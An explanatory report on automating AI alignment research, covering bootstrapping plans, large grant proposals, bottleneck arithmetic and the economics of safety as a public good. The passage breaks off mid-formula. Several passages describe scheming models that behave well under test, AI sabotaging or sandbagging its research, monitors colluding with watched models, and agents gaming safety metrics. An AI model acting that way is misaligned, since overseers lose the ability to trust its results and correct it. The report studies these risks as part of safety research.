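# Automating Alignment Research: Whether Safety Can Be Scaled, Publicly Funded and Trusted

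## What automating alignment research means, and what a public good is

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do research meant to make later, more powerful AI systems safe. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier developers), already delegate parts of this work to their own models, and many researchers hope that AI will eventually do most of it. One reason is that there are few human specialists. When OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. By 2025 the number had grown sixfold, but safety was still a small fraction of AI research.

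The scalability argument is that if AI can do alignment research, money and computing power will limit how much gets done, rather than the number of human experts. Some people take this as a reason for governments to pay for the work, because safety research looks like what economists call a public good. Both the scalability argument and the case for public funding depend on exactly what AI would be doing and what the public would be paying for.

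### Alignment, and how it differs from capabilities

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, even where nobody can check what it does. The term concerns what a system is trying to do, not how clever it is or whether its user is a decent person. Transformer points out that an aligned AI could fail at its task because it isn't clever enough, or run a huge phishing campaign for a scammer.

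Most of the difficulty lies in the last clause of the definition. A developer can read a chatbot's answers but can't review everything an agent does over weeks of unsupervised work. It also can't safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious damage. Researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming system would have good reason to behave well during tests, so good results would be weaker evidence of safety than its developers would like.

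Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems aligned and how to tell whether they are. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. The two overlap a good deal in practice, since both involve training models and running experiments on them, and some safety measures also make a system more capable.

Capabilities researchers and alignment researchers differ in the feedback they get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the capabilities researcher's loop of training a model, scoring it on a benchmark, adjusting the training and repeating. Alignment researchers would like to run the same loop, scoring a model on whether it takes harmful actions that nobody intended once it is deployed, but waiting for that signal would be too dangerous.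 So they work with proxies, which are measurable things, such as benchmark scores, that stand in for alignment because it can't be measured directly. Other proxies include tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal workings, and trials of a safety method on weaker models.

Suppose a model answers 98% of the questions in such a test honestly. It may be honest, it may have recognised the test, or the questions may not resemble situations in which it would gain from lying. The score would be the same in each case, so somebody has to judge which explanation is right.

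### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

That last step is an example of what the alignment researcher Jan Leike called a fuzzy task in 2024. Fuzzy tasks require judgements that people can dispute, such as what a research paper implies. Success at a crisp task can be checked against a clear standard, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid or an experiment's code runs without crashing. Most tasks lie between the two.

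Tasks can be fuzzy for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a two-part series on testing AI capabilities, separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to verify. It also notes that few fuzzy tasks make it into benchmarks because they are hard to grade, so we learn little from benchmark results about how well AI performs them. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, adds danger as a third reason. An engineer can load a test bridge until it collapses and learn from the wreckage, but alignment may lack tasks where the outcome itself gives feedback and a bad outcome is tolerable.

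People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people's answers are reliable enough to train an AI system on. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks that cause trouble because human judgement on them is wrong in systematic ways. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves must travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and more reviewers with the same training would not have helped. They abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

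A task can also look crisper than it is. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another, produces a seemingly clear count of failures. But a person or an AI system has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment, interpret what the model did there and decide how to present the results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small choices affect the larger judgement of whether the experiment was valid.

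### Three types of work to automate

Some parts of alignment research are fuzzier than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in November, divides the work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work.

Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments, taking as given what counts as aligned. One example is experiments on "model organisms", named after the fruit flies of biology laboratories. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how researchers build a toy setting in which a real model misbehaves, see how easily the misbehaviour arises, and then test remedies where they can measure success and failure. Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research suits current AI best, because it uses nearly the same skills as capabilities research, which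 developers are automating anyway. He excludes the design of benchmarks and metrics from this category because it takes the kind of judgement he classes as conceptual work, though in current practice it is closely tied to the experiments and is often the hardest part of them.

Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what researchers should aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. One example is working out what an honesty test should count as a lie. No experiment gives the answer, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this type of research is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable sign of progress. Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, draws a similar distinction in his long essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Much empirical alignment research looks to him like normal science, which humanity has a decent record of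 evaluating. The available check on conceptual research is people thinking about it, which he considers comparatively weak. David Africa, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2026 that AI could help brainstorm formal definitions of a safety problem but could not replace human judgement about whether a definition captures the right concern. He did not expect this to change within 18 months.

Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering, and empirical research to science. An AI system might do this work by searching a model's training data for material that would teach it bad behavior, or by monitoring the model during training. Developers already use another form, in which an AI system grades a model's answers and the training process rewards those with good grades.

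Success at one of these types of work does not guarantee success at the others. Direct work might in principle produce an entirely safe model, but Cotton-Barratt doubts that anyone could be very confident of the model's safety without better conceptual research, and the same methods might fail on the next generation. He also allows that developers could be better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, training a model to score as well as possible on the best available metric could leave it less aligned than following the developers' best guess would. He thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, since it could help to automate the other types of work.

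### From Leike's proposal to late 2026

The best-known proposal for handing alignment research to AI is "A minimal viable product for alignment", which Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 29 March 2022. In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use, and Leike wanted the equivalent for alignment. He argued that humans might never find a complete solution by themselves, but they could set the smaller goal of building an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then let it help align its more capable successors. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either, since it could do useful research without access to the open internet. Leike also relied on the claim that recognising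 a good idea is often easier than having one.

Carlsmith later set a higher bar, defining the goal as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that building this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system far smarter than any human. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build this too, and would then have a great deal of fast help with the remaining work. Humans could stay involved in the research after reaching that level. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which they no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

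OpenAI adopted the plan as company policy on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its stated goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In this report, an automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human help. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its efforts and "iteratively align superintelligence". To check the method, the team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its techniques caught them.

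Bowkis and colleagues have since sketched what such iteration could look like. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work alongside human researchers on its successor, Agent N+1. What they produce at the end is an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely it is that the next AI system is safe to deploy. In the paper's narrower formulation it is an estimate of

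P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

the probability that the successor is not scheming, given everything that the research has turned up. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The chain needs a first agent that is not scheming, and it needs each step up in capability to be small enough for the previous agent to cope with. An assessment can be a formal document, but it can also be as loose as a survey of what the research staff think.

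OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be spent over the four years. The promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before it was a year old. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team.

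By late 2026, AI agents could write the code for an alignment experiment, run it and plot the results under some human supervision. In experiments at Anthropic, they had also searched for methods that improved a metric chosen by the researchers. People still chose most of the questions and metrics, and judged overall whether a new model was safe.

### What a public good is

A public good is both non-rival, meaning one party can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning it is hard to keep others from using it. A street lamp is an example, because one more pedestrian leaves no less light for the others, and the people who paid for the lamp can't easily keep the light from those who didn't. The table shows what happens when a good lacks one or both of these properties, with everyday examples alongside international ones from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*,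 by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

| | Others can be shut out | Others cannot easily be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a sandwich, an oil reserve | Common good: a free car park, ocean fish stocks |
| **One party's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: a television subscription, a satellite network | Public good: a street lamp, a stable climate |

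The classification matters because markets tend to supply too little of a public good. Everyone can enjoy it whether or not they paid, so everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else to pay. Blomquist and colleagues apply this to AI safety, arguing that a company bears the cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. But "AI safety" covers many things, and the results of the two tests differ among them.

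A published research finding passes both tests. Say a team discovers that a certain training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, and puts the paper online. One developer can act on the result without using it up, and nobody can realistically stop a competitor on another continent from doing the same. Blomquist and colleagues list academic journals as club goods, but a subscription restricts access to the journal much more than to the finding, which its discoverers can repeat in a talk or a free preprint. A developer can keep a finding from others by leaving it unpublished. A result in a company's internal files is still non-rival, but outsiders don't get to use it. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share the fruits of the Superalignment effort broadly, but a developer is free to decide otherwise.

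The AI labour that produced the finding fails both tests. While chips are running an agent on one alignment experiment, the same capacity cannot do anything else, and whoever controls the chips decides who may use them. That makes AI labour a private good, like the working hours of a laboratory technician. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are non-rival because a second copy takes nothing from the first. But using the weights for research means running them, which takes scarce chips and electricity.

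A safer commercial model is harder to classify. Its developer can refuse access, so the model fails the second test. It mostly passes the first, since one customer's use barely affects another's until the servers are full. This makes it closest to a club good. Yet it may also have spillovers, which are benefits or harms that fall on people other than the one who pays for the activity. If the model is less likely to help a criminal or escape its developer's control, people who have never used it are a little safer too, and nobody can charge them for that. This lower risk looks like a public good, even though the model itself is not one. How much the risk falls also depends on the other models in circulation, because a safer model does little for bystanders if a competitor's careless release can do the same damage.

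## The case that AI labour lets alignment research scale with money

The scalability argument starts from the fact that AI labour is a private good, so anyone who can pay for the chips can buy more of it. Leike wrote in 2022 that a shortage of talent was holding alignment research back, because the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them.

### From money to research

Human researchers are few, and training more takes years. The field has grown, but money still can't produce experienced researchers quickly, because someone has to find promising students and senior researchers need time to supervise them. According to *From a grants economy to a gifts economy*, an essay on research funding, the field could not use a huge influx of money even with a thousand times as many grantmakers, because it lacks the talent and ideas. The essay acknowledges that automated research may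 one day fill the gap.

AI labour has no such delay. Training a model is slow and expensive, but afterwards its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Customers pay by use, so a small non-profit could rent a thousand agents for one week and none the next. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, describes a future in which many thousands of copies work in parallel, each about as productive as a top researcher at a frontier developer. If such labour were for sale, a grant could start to produce research within weeks.

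Somebody still has to decide which of the results are good. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he expected a lot of leverage from automation because good ideas are easier to recognise than to have. One person might be able to pick out the best few of a thousand research ideas, even though nobody could come up with that many in a week. If Leike is wrong about this, extra agents would only produce more papers that nobody could sort.

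Extra computing power also has to keep producing useful results. A funder can spend it on more tasks or on letting the AI work longer on each one, but until recently longer work helped only up to a point. According to James Tillman in Forethought's *ForeWord* (November 2026), early reasoning models stopped improving at roughly the length of reasoning they had practised in training. A model trained on tasks of up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would stop improving at about that length. Some newer models go on improving well beyond their training length, though Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the past year and perhaps only in some fields. He expects the gains to extend furthest in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where incremental progress is easy to recognise. If he is right, a dollar of computing power will achieve more on crisp alignment tasks than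 on fuzzy ones.

### How each generation would help to align the next

Copies of today's AI can only do the research that today's AI is capable of. The bootstrapping plan, which Bowkis and colleagues sketch as a chain from Agent N to Agent N+1 and onwards, is supposed to remove that limit. With each round, the labour for sale would become more capable as well as more plentiful.

Leike returned to the plan in a January 2026 blog post, *Alignment is not solved*, and asked for a model that researchers trust more than themselves to do alignment research well. He expects researchers to be able to read and understand the model's work, since it would be working at about human level in their own field. He also expects the model to emerge from many small improvements to existing models, which would give developers time to adjust their safeguards as they go.

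*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* identifies problems with the naive plan in which a developer builds an AI as good as a top researcher and then asks it to "solve alignment". The developer would have no particular reason to trust the AI with the job and would not have specified what the job was. The developer would also have trouble recognising a good plan unless people had already thought hard about how to judge one.

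The post recommends building procedures in advance, so that developers can use each new model for safety work on the day it is ready. One example is trusted monitoring, in which a model that the developer has reason to trust watches the actions of another that it doesn't. Before the new model exists, staff write tests for whether a monitor would collude with the model it is watching, and find ways to detect a model that underperforms on purpose. When the model arrives, they run the tests and decide whether it can act as a monitor or needs to be monitored. Then they put it to work under supervision, for example on attacking the company's safeguards. Developers also need a way to measure or reduce a model's awareness of being tested before they rely on the test results.

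Carlsmith says the plan requires an AI capable of alignment research. He thinks this condition will probably be met in time, because a system able to escape human control should also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts. Getting it to do this research is harder, because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and someone has to do the tedious work of building tools and training tasks specifically for it. Researchers also have to be able to evaluate what the AI produces, and the AI must not sabotage its research or hold back effort.

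Carlsmith would therefore begin with empirical research, which is easier to check, and use large amounts of it to find better ways to evaluate and automate conceptual research. He warns that a developer with a suitable AI could still fail by not giving it enough time, chips or staff. More money would help directly with chips and staff, but it would do very little to stop an AI from sabotaging its own research.

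### A proposal for grants of $100 million

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* asks what safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into predictable gains. One candidate is training a monitor against a model that keeps learning to evade it. According to the post, spending $1 million or more on this should bring reliable improvement with the right set-up, but $1 million is only a thousandth of $1 billion.

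A year later, in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2026) proposed paying people to close the gap. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research but posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong on 3 April as his personal opinion. He thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so he wants funders to pay better salaries and let safety organisations grow faster. Because he doubts that this alone can put enough money to use in time, he also wants funders to invite teams to build pipelines, meaning procedures that AI agents can carry out at scale, and to promise rapid funding for any pipeline that turns more money into more safety.

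The money would arrive in steps. The figures are his illustrations.

| Grant | Computing and running the pipeline | Staff and overheads | Evidence the funder wants first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million for a year | $3 million | $2 million | A sketch of the pipeline, ideally with early results |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | A graph of safety against money spent that convinces both sides |
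| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | For example, four more points on the graph with little or no fall in returns |

The last step might come only a few months after the previous one, and by then about 93% of the grant would go on running the pipeline. Non-profits, universities and companies could apply, but they would have to publish enough detail to benefit the public. A successful team could then help frontier developers adopt its methods, join one of those developers, start a company, or try to scale up again to $1 billion.

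The vertical axis of the graph needs a numerical measure of safety. Hobbhahn's example is a count of seriously misaligned "features" (patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts), including only finds that a human expert would agree are serious, varied and of high quality. One commenter on the post was unsure what such a count would mean, since even a well-behaved model needs some internal concept of bad behaviour to recognise it. The commenter also pointed out that $100 million is a sizeable fraction of the money available for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so a good score should mean the team has removed a sizeable fraction of the risk.

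Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the most obvious area for a grant. Researchers can insert artificial failures into records of real agents at work, or stage semi-realistic failures in test environments, and he thinks they could produce millions of high-quality examples. They can also set attacking agents against defending ones and improve both. Almost every part of the problem has a score that agents can try to raise. Hobbhahn discloses a commercial interest, because Apollo is building a monitoring product around its research.

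He would also pay for automated auditing, in which one agent puts another model into situations that might bring out serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri already does this, but he finds its situations too unrealistic and too similar. A related project would give the auditing agent access to the model's internal features as well as its behaviour. Tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, look harder to scale because someone has to judge whether each test is realistic and valid. His best guess at how to scale them is to combine a large library of realistic situations with a list of feared failures, and have agents build a test for each pairing.

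Hobbhahn's most ambitious candidate is automated conceptual research, which he calls the "holy grail" of such grants, though he expects many of these projects to fail early. In his experience, current models produce poor ideas about scheming, evaluation and monitoring, and seem to give any answer rather than try to give a good one. A grant might pay for training tasks and datasets to improve this. The same methods could help capabilities research, so he wants grantees to be careful about what they publish and willing to shut down a project.

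In total, Hobbhahn suggests that the field spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year over the next two to three years. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026. The bottom of Hobbhahn's range is therefore about what one funder already planned to spend on AI grants of all kinds, and the top is fifty times that. A single grant of $108 million would be more than two and a half times the $40 million that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend on a whole round of technical research grants in 2025. Government efforts are also on this smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners had raised £27 million for their Alignment Project.

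Large grants for automated work would save grantmakers effort. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. They could give $100 million to one pipeline far more easily than to a hundred small teams, although they would need to be much more confident in the pipeline.

Hobbhahn himself raises the worry that teams will "goodhart" their metrics, a reference to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. He answers "Maybe", and says he would look for metrics that are harder to game. If every metric in a programme ended up gamed, he would count that as useful negative evidence and probably stop the programme. The funding steps do limit the damage, since a funder would have spent $19 million before having to decide on the $108 million. But stopping the programme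 depends on somebody noticing the gaming. If the agents found a way to raise the number without making anything safer, and nobody could tell, the graph would look the same as if the research had succeeded, and the programme would get its next grant.

### Work that resists speeding up

Some safety work would be slow even with unlimited research agents. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* gives the example of physical security, where a single improvement to hardware or buildings can take months or years. Changing how people behave is also slow. A company run like a start-up can't quickly adopt the habits of a military organisation, and the post suggests that handling advanced AI may require something closer to those habits.

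Company politics can also slow alignment research. Some safety methods involve training a model at full scale, and researchers who want to test one must persuade their managers to give up chips just when every other team wants them. An outside grant could buy a lot of AI labour without solving this problem.

Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is good enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, rejects the forecast's assumption that alignment research will speed up along with AI capabilities. It argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, which takes time however good the AI is.

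This is a reason to spend some of the money early, on the people and procedures that must be in place when the AI labour arrives. It does not show that the labour will be of little use. Its usefulness depends on the share of the total work that is slow, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work in a research project and does it *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* years, so

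speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 years, a speed-up of about 4.8. If AI does 95% of the work, the speed-up is about 17. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
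|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

We can treat *k* as what money buys. If a funder has automated 80% of the work and then pays for AI that is ten times faster, the speed-up rises only from 4.8 to 5.0. Raising the automated share from 80% to 95% would more than triple the pace. The scalability argument is therefore strong when humans do a tiny share of the work, but rather weak when they do a fifth of it.

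Running many projects in parallel doesn't remove this limit. If each project needs 20 hours of human attention where it used to need 100, the same staff can finish at most five times as many projects, however many agents are available. The funder could hire more staff, but then the slow supply of trained people again limits how much research gets done.

In a footnote to *Alignment is not solved*, Leike mentions an informal poll of Anthropic's alignment managers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They would have given up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Taken literally, their answers imply that the tools made the remaining staff about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Yet the same post reports that Claude was by then writing almost all of the team's research code. The gain may have been this modest because writing code had never taken up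 that much of a researcher's time, or because checking the AI's code used up some of the time it saved. The poll measured only preferences, so it can't be used to decide between these explanations, and models have improved since.

### Is judgement the part that stays slow?

The formula does not specify what the slow part is. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) answers that it is formalisation and research taste. Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study. Research taste is the ability to tell which questions are worth the effort.

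Africa thinks AI will automate a task sooner if the task is easy to specify, its output is easy to check, feedback is quick, training data is plentiful and the work draws on few fields at once. Running an experiment from a clear specification largely meets these conditions, and in March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all such work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected slower but real progress on more open-ended work, such as designing a new test for flattery or adapting a known method to a new setting.

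Formalisation does badly on the same criteria. One of Africa's examples is specifying what it would mean for one model to "align" its successor, in enough detail to write the procedure as pseudocode. Aligning a successor is the central step of the bootstrapping plan. In three of the five research agendas he was reviewing, the researchers said explicitly that they had not yet found the right crisp questions.

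Africa guesses that brainstorming definitions with AI will make formalisation about twice as fast. If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast and, in line with his guess, people do the remaining 20% twice as fast, the formula gives an overall speed-up of about 9 instead of 4.8. That would be very welcome, but most of the extra AI labour would still go unused until people decided what it should do.

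As a result, his advice to funders differs sharply from Hobbhahn's. He would stop paying for the capacity to implement experiments and spend heavily on researchers with good taste and on tools that let them direct many agents. His evidence comes mostly from conversations with people at the frontier developers. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin" and knows of no good benchmark for it. He has low confidence in his recommendation to hire many researchers with good taste.

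Leike disagrees about the size of the problem. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on research. Suppose the fraction is 2%, or one hour in a 50-hour project. If AI did the other 49 hours of work 100 times as fast, the project would take about an hour and a half, a speed-up of 34. But Leike's estimate comes from a time when researchers did much of the work themselves and understood it as they went along. If human time rose to five hours because researchers had to make sense of work done by agents, the speed-up would fall to 9.

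Leike also expects AI judgement to improve, or at least to matter less. Developers could train models on examples of good research taste. They could also let agents try many things that a person with better taste would have skipped, keep the interesting findings, and have the agents replicate those many times. This would use cheap labour to reduce the need for expensive judgement, as the scalability argument requires, though somebody must still recognise which findings are interesting. He reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses for research, but admits that the team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year.

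One way around the difficulty is to give agents only those parts of alignment research where progress can be measured numerically. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) did this for ten known failures, and warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The share of alignment research that such measurable problems make up therefore matters for the formula.

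Africa's own doubts lend some support to Leike's view. He wonders whether taste is a separate ability, or whether an AI could find by search what people reach by intuition. Better ways of checking claims about alignment would also turn some formalisation into ordinary technical work, and he thinks either change could come suddenly. One person he spoke to thought that by the end of 2026 humans might no longer have better views than AI on research directions, a forecast Africa calls highly speculative.

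Hobbhahn, too, expects models to improve rapidly at conceptual work if developers can train them on it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. But suitable tasks are hard to find, because the grader, whether a person or another model, has to understand the concepts well enough to tell a good answer from one that only sounds good.

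## The case that this makes government spending worth more

Published safety findings are a public good, so markets tend to supply too few of them. Until now, a government trying to correct this would have struggled to spend a large sum well, because so few people could do the work. AI labour is available to anyone who can pay, and governments can pay the most. If AI agents can do much of the work, each public dollar should buy more safety than before.

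### Why companies do too little safety research

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would spare each of ten developers $3 million in accidents and repairs. The project would save them $30 million in total, so it is worth doing. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $7 million, while one that waits for a competitor to pay gains $3 million. All ten may therefore wait. The project would also make the public safer, but the developers can't charge the public for that.

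In a March 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues describe this as free-riding. They accept that a company can hold back a safety technique for a while, for example through intellectual property rights. But they expect the knowledge to influence the rest of the field eventually, since AI researchers have usually shared their papers and code openly. A company therefore could not keep the whole benefit to itself for long.

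The problem is worse for some kinds of safety research than others. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition already pushes developers to fix frequent, visible failures. A company that stopped its chatbot from making things up would win customers from its rivals, so it has good reason to pay for the research. Competition does less to prevent rare catastrophes, because customers can't easily see that one model is slightly less likely than another to cause one.

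Trout makes a similar distinction between refining a known technique and exploring a new one. Companies have worked hard on refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Exploratory research has a large cost that a company must pay before it knows whether the idea works, and if it does, competitors can copy it without paying that cost. Economists also find that ideas and algorithms spill over to other firms more often than physical assets do. Trout strongly suspects that the result is too little exploratory safety research and calls public grants "essential" for correcting this.

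The evidence that companies underinvest is suggestive. Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that work on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. But a survey of what researchers want is weak evidence of how much safety research society should fund. The theoretical argument is stronger because it relies only on the spillovers and the upfront costs.

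Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the article proposes making developers insure themselves against catastrophes. A single insurer, perhaps owned jointly by the developers, could then fund research for all of them, and none could benefit without paying. But Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products, so that work would still need grants.

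### Large budgets and few researchers

Governments could fund much more alignment research than is funded today. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) estimates that the world spends under $400 million a year on alignment, or less than 0.0004% of global GDP. He calls the figure rough and generous. Fox, who works at a Berlin think tank, proposes a government-backed Global Alignment Fund. Eleven countries had set up AI safety institutes or promised to, and he calculates that 1% of their public research budgets would raise global alignment spending almost tenfold.

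That would mean roughly $3.5 billion of new money a year. About 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, so the fund would have had nearly $6 million a year for each of them. Some of the money could have trained newcomers, but in the short run much of it would have gone to higher salaries and weaker projects. Fox's case doesn't depend on automation. He also allows that alignment may be unsolvable, but thinks a failed effort would at least give policymakers important information.

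AI labour would make the $3.5 billion much easier to absorb, because little of it would go on staff and overheads. In Hobbhahn's *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, the largest grant is $108 million, of which only $8 million goes on these. The $3.5 billion would cover about 32 such grants, with around $260 million going on staff and overheads, which is still a lot for a small field. The fund would also need to find 32 pipelines worth funding.

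Public money of this kind suits some safety problems better than others. Blomquist and colleagues describe "single best-shot" goods, for which one success is enough. If one team finds a reliable way to prove that a system is safe, everyone can use it, so it makes sense to concentrate resources on the search. For "weakest link" goods, the result depends on whoever does worst. A country could fund a lot of alignment research and still be in danger from a developer elsewhere who ignored it.

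Countries can free-ride on each other just as companies do, and a government may fear that its rivals will spend their money on more powerful AI instead. But Blomquist and colleagues also note that some states may belong to what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", meaning they have enough resources and enough to gain that they will provide a public good even if nobody else contributes. The United States might be in this position if a safer AI industry were worth more to its residents than the research would cost.

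### Few authors make the link

The two halves of the argument usually appear separately. Authors who discuss safety as a public good seldom mention automated research, and those who propose automated research seldom mention governments. Hobbhahn, for instance, addresses his proposal to "funders" without naming governments among them.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, comes close to making this case in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of policy proposals. It argues that markets undersupply public goods and give companies too little reason to prevent some of the risks from AI. It calls for public investment to correct this, focused on the areas where AI is advancing fastest. It also wants science agencies to reform their grants, because AI-driven research needs computing power and engineers that universities lack, and because a month lost to paperwork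 holds up more research when one scientist directs a team of AI agents. But the foreword is about science and defensive technology in general, and doesn't argue that automation makes public spending on alignment more valuable.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also links automation to public money, again for science as a whole. It describes foundational theory as close to a pure public good and suggests heavily subsidised public reserves of computing power, because an automated scientist can't start work without resources. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is about safety, but deals more with planning than budgets. It recommends that a centralised project to build AI with general, human-like abilities list in advance the safety research it will give to automated researchers.

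The US government seems to have accepted a version of the argument for science in general. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed research, although it expected total federal research funding to fall the next year (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the methods that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The agencies value an average American life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also compares AI's existential risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up around 4% of its GDP in lost economic activity to deal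 with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In his model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. The model counts only the welfare of people alive today. The result depends mainly on five numbers.

| Quantity | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction if society spends nothing | 1% |
| φ (phi) | Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 0.5 |
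| ξ (xi) | Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| *T* | Years until the risk arrives | 10 |
| Value of life | What an average American's remaining life is worth today | $10 million |

If society spends *n* years' worth of GDP in total, the risk that remains is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ].

With the baseline values, spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it only to 0.625%, because less removable risk would be left. No amount of spending could get it below 0.5%.

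The next step is to find what society would be willing to pay (WTP) to remove all the removable risk. Jones takes a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. The risk arrives in ten years, when this person will have 30 years left, so he reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After a small discount for the delay, this is about 120 times a year's consumption per person. The removable risk is half of 1%, so

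WTP = 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6,

or 60% of one year's GDP.

In Jones's slides from August 2025, an approximation turns this into a simple rule. Spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × *T* × WTP > 1,

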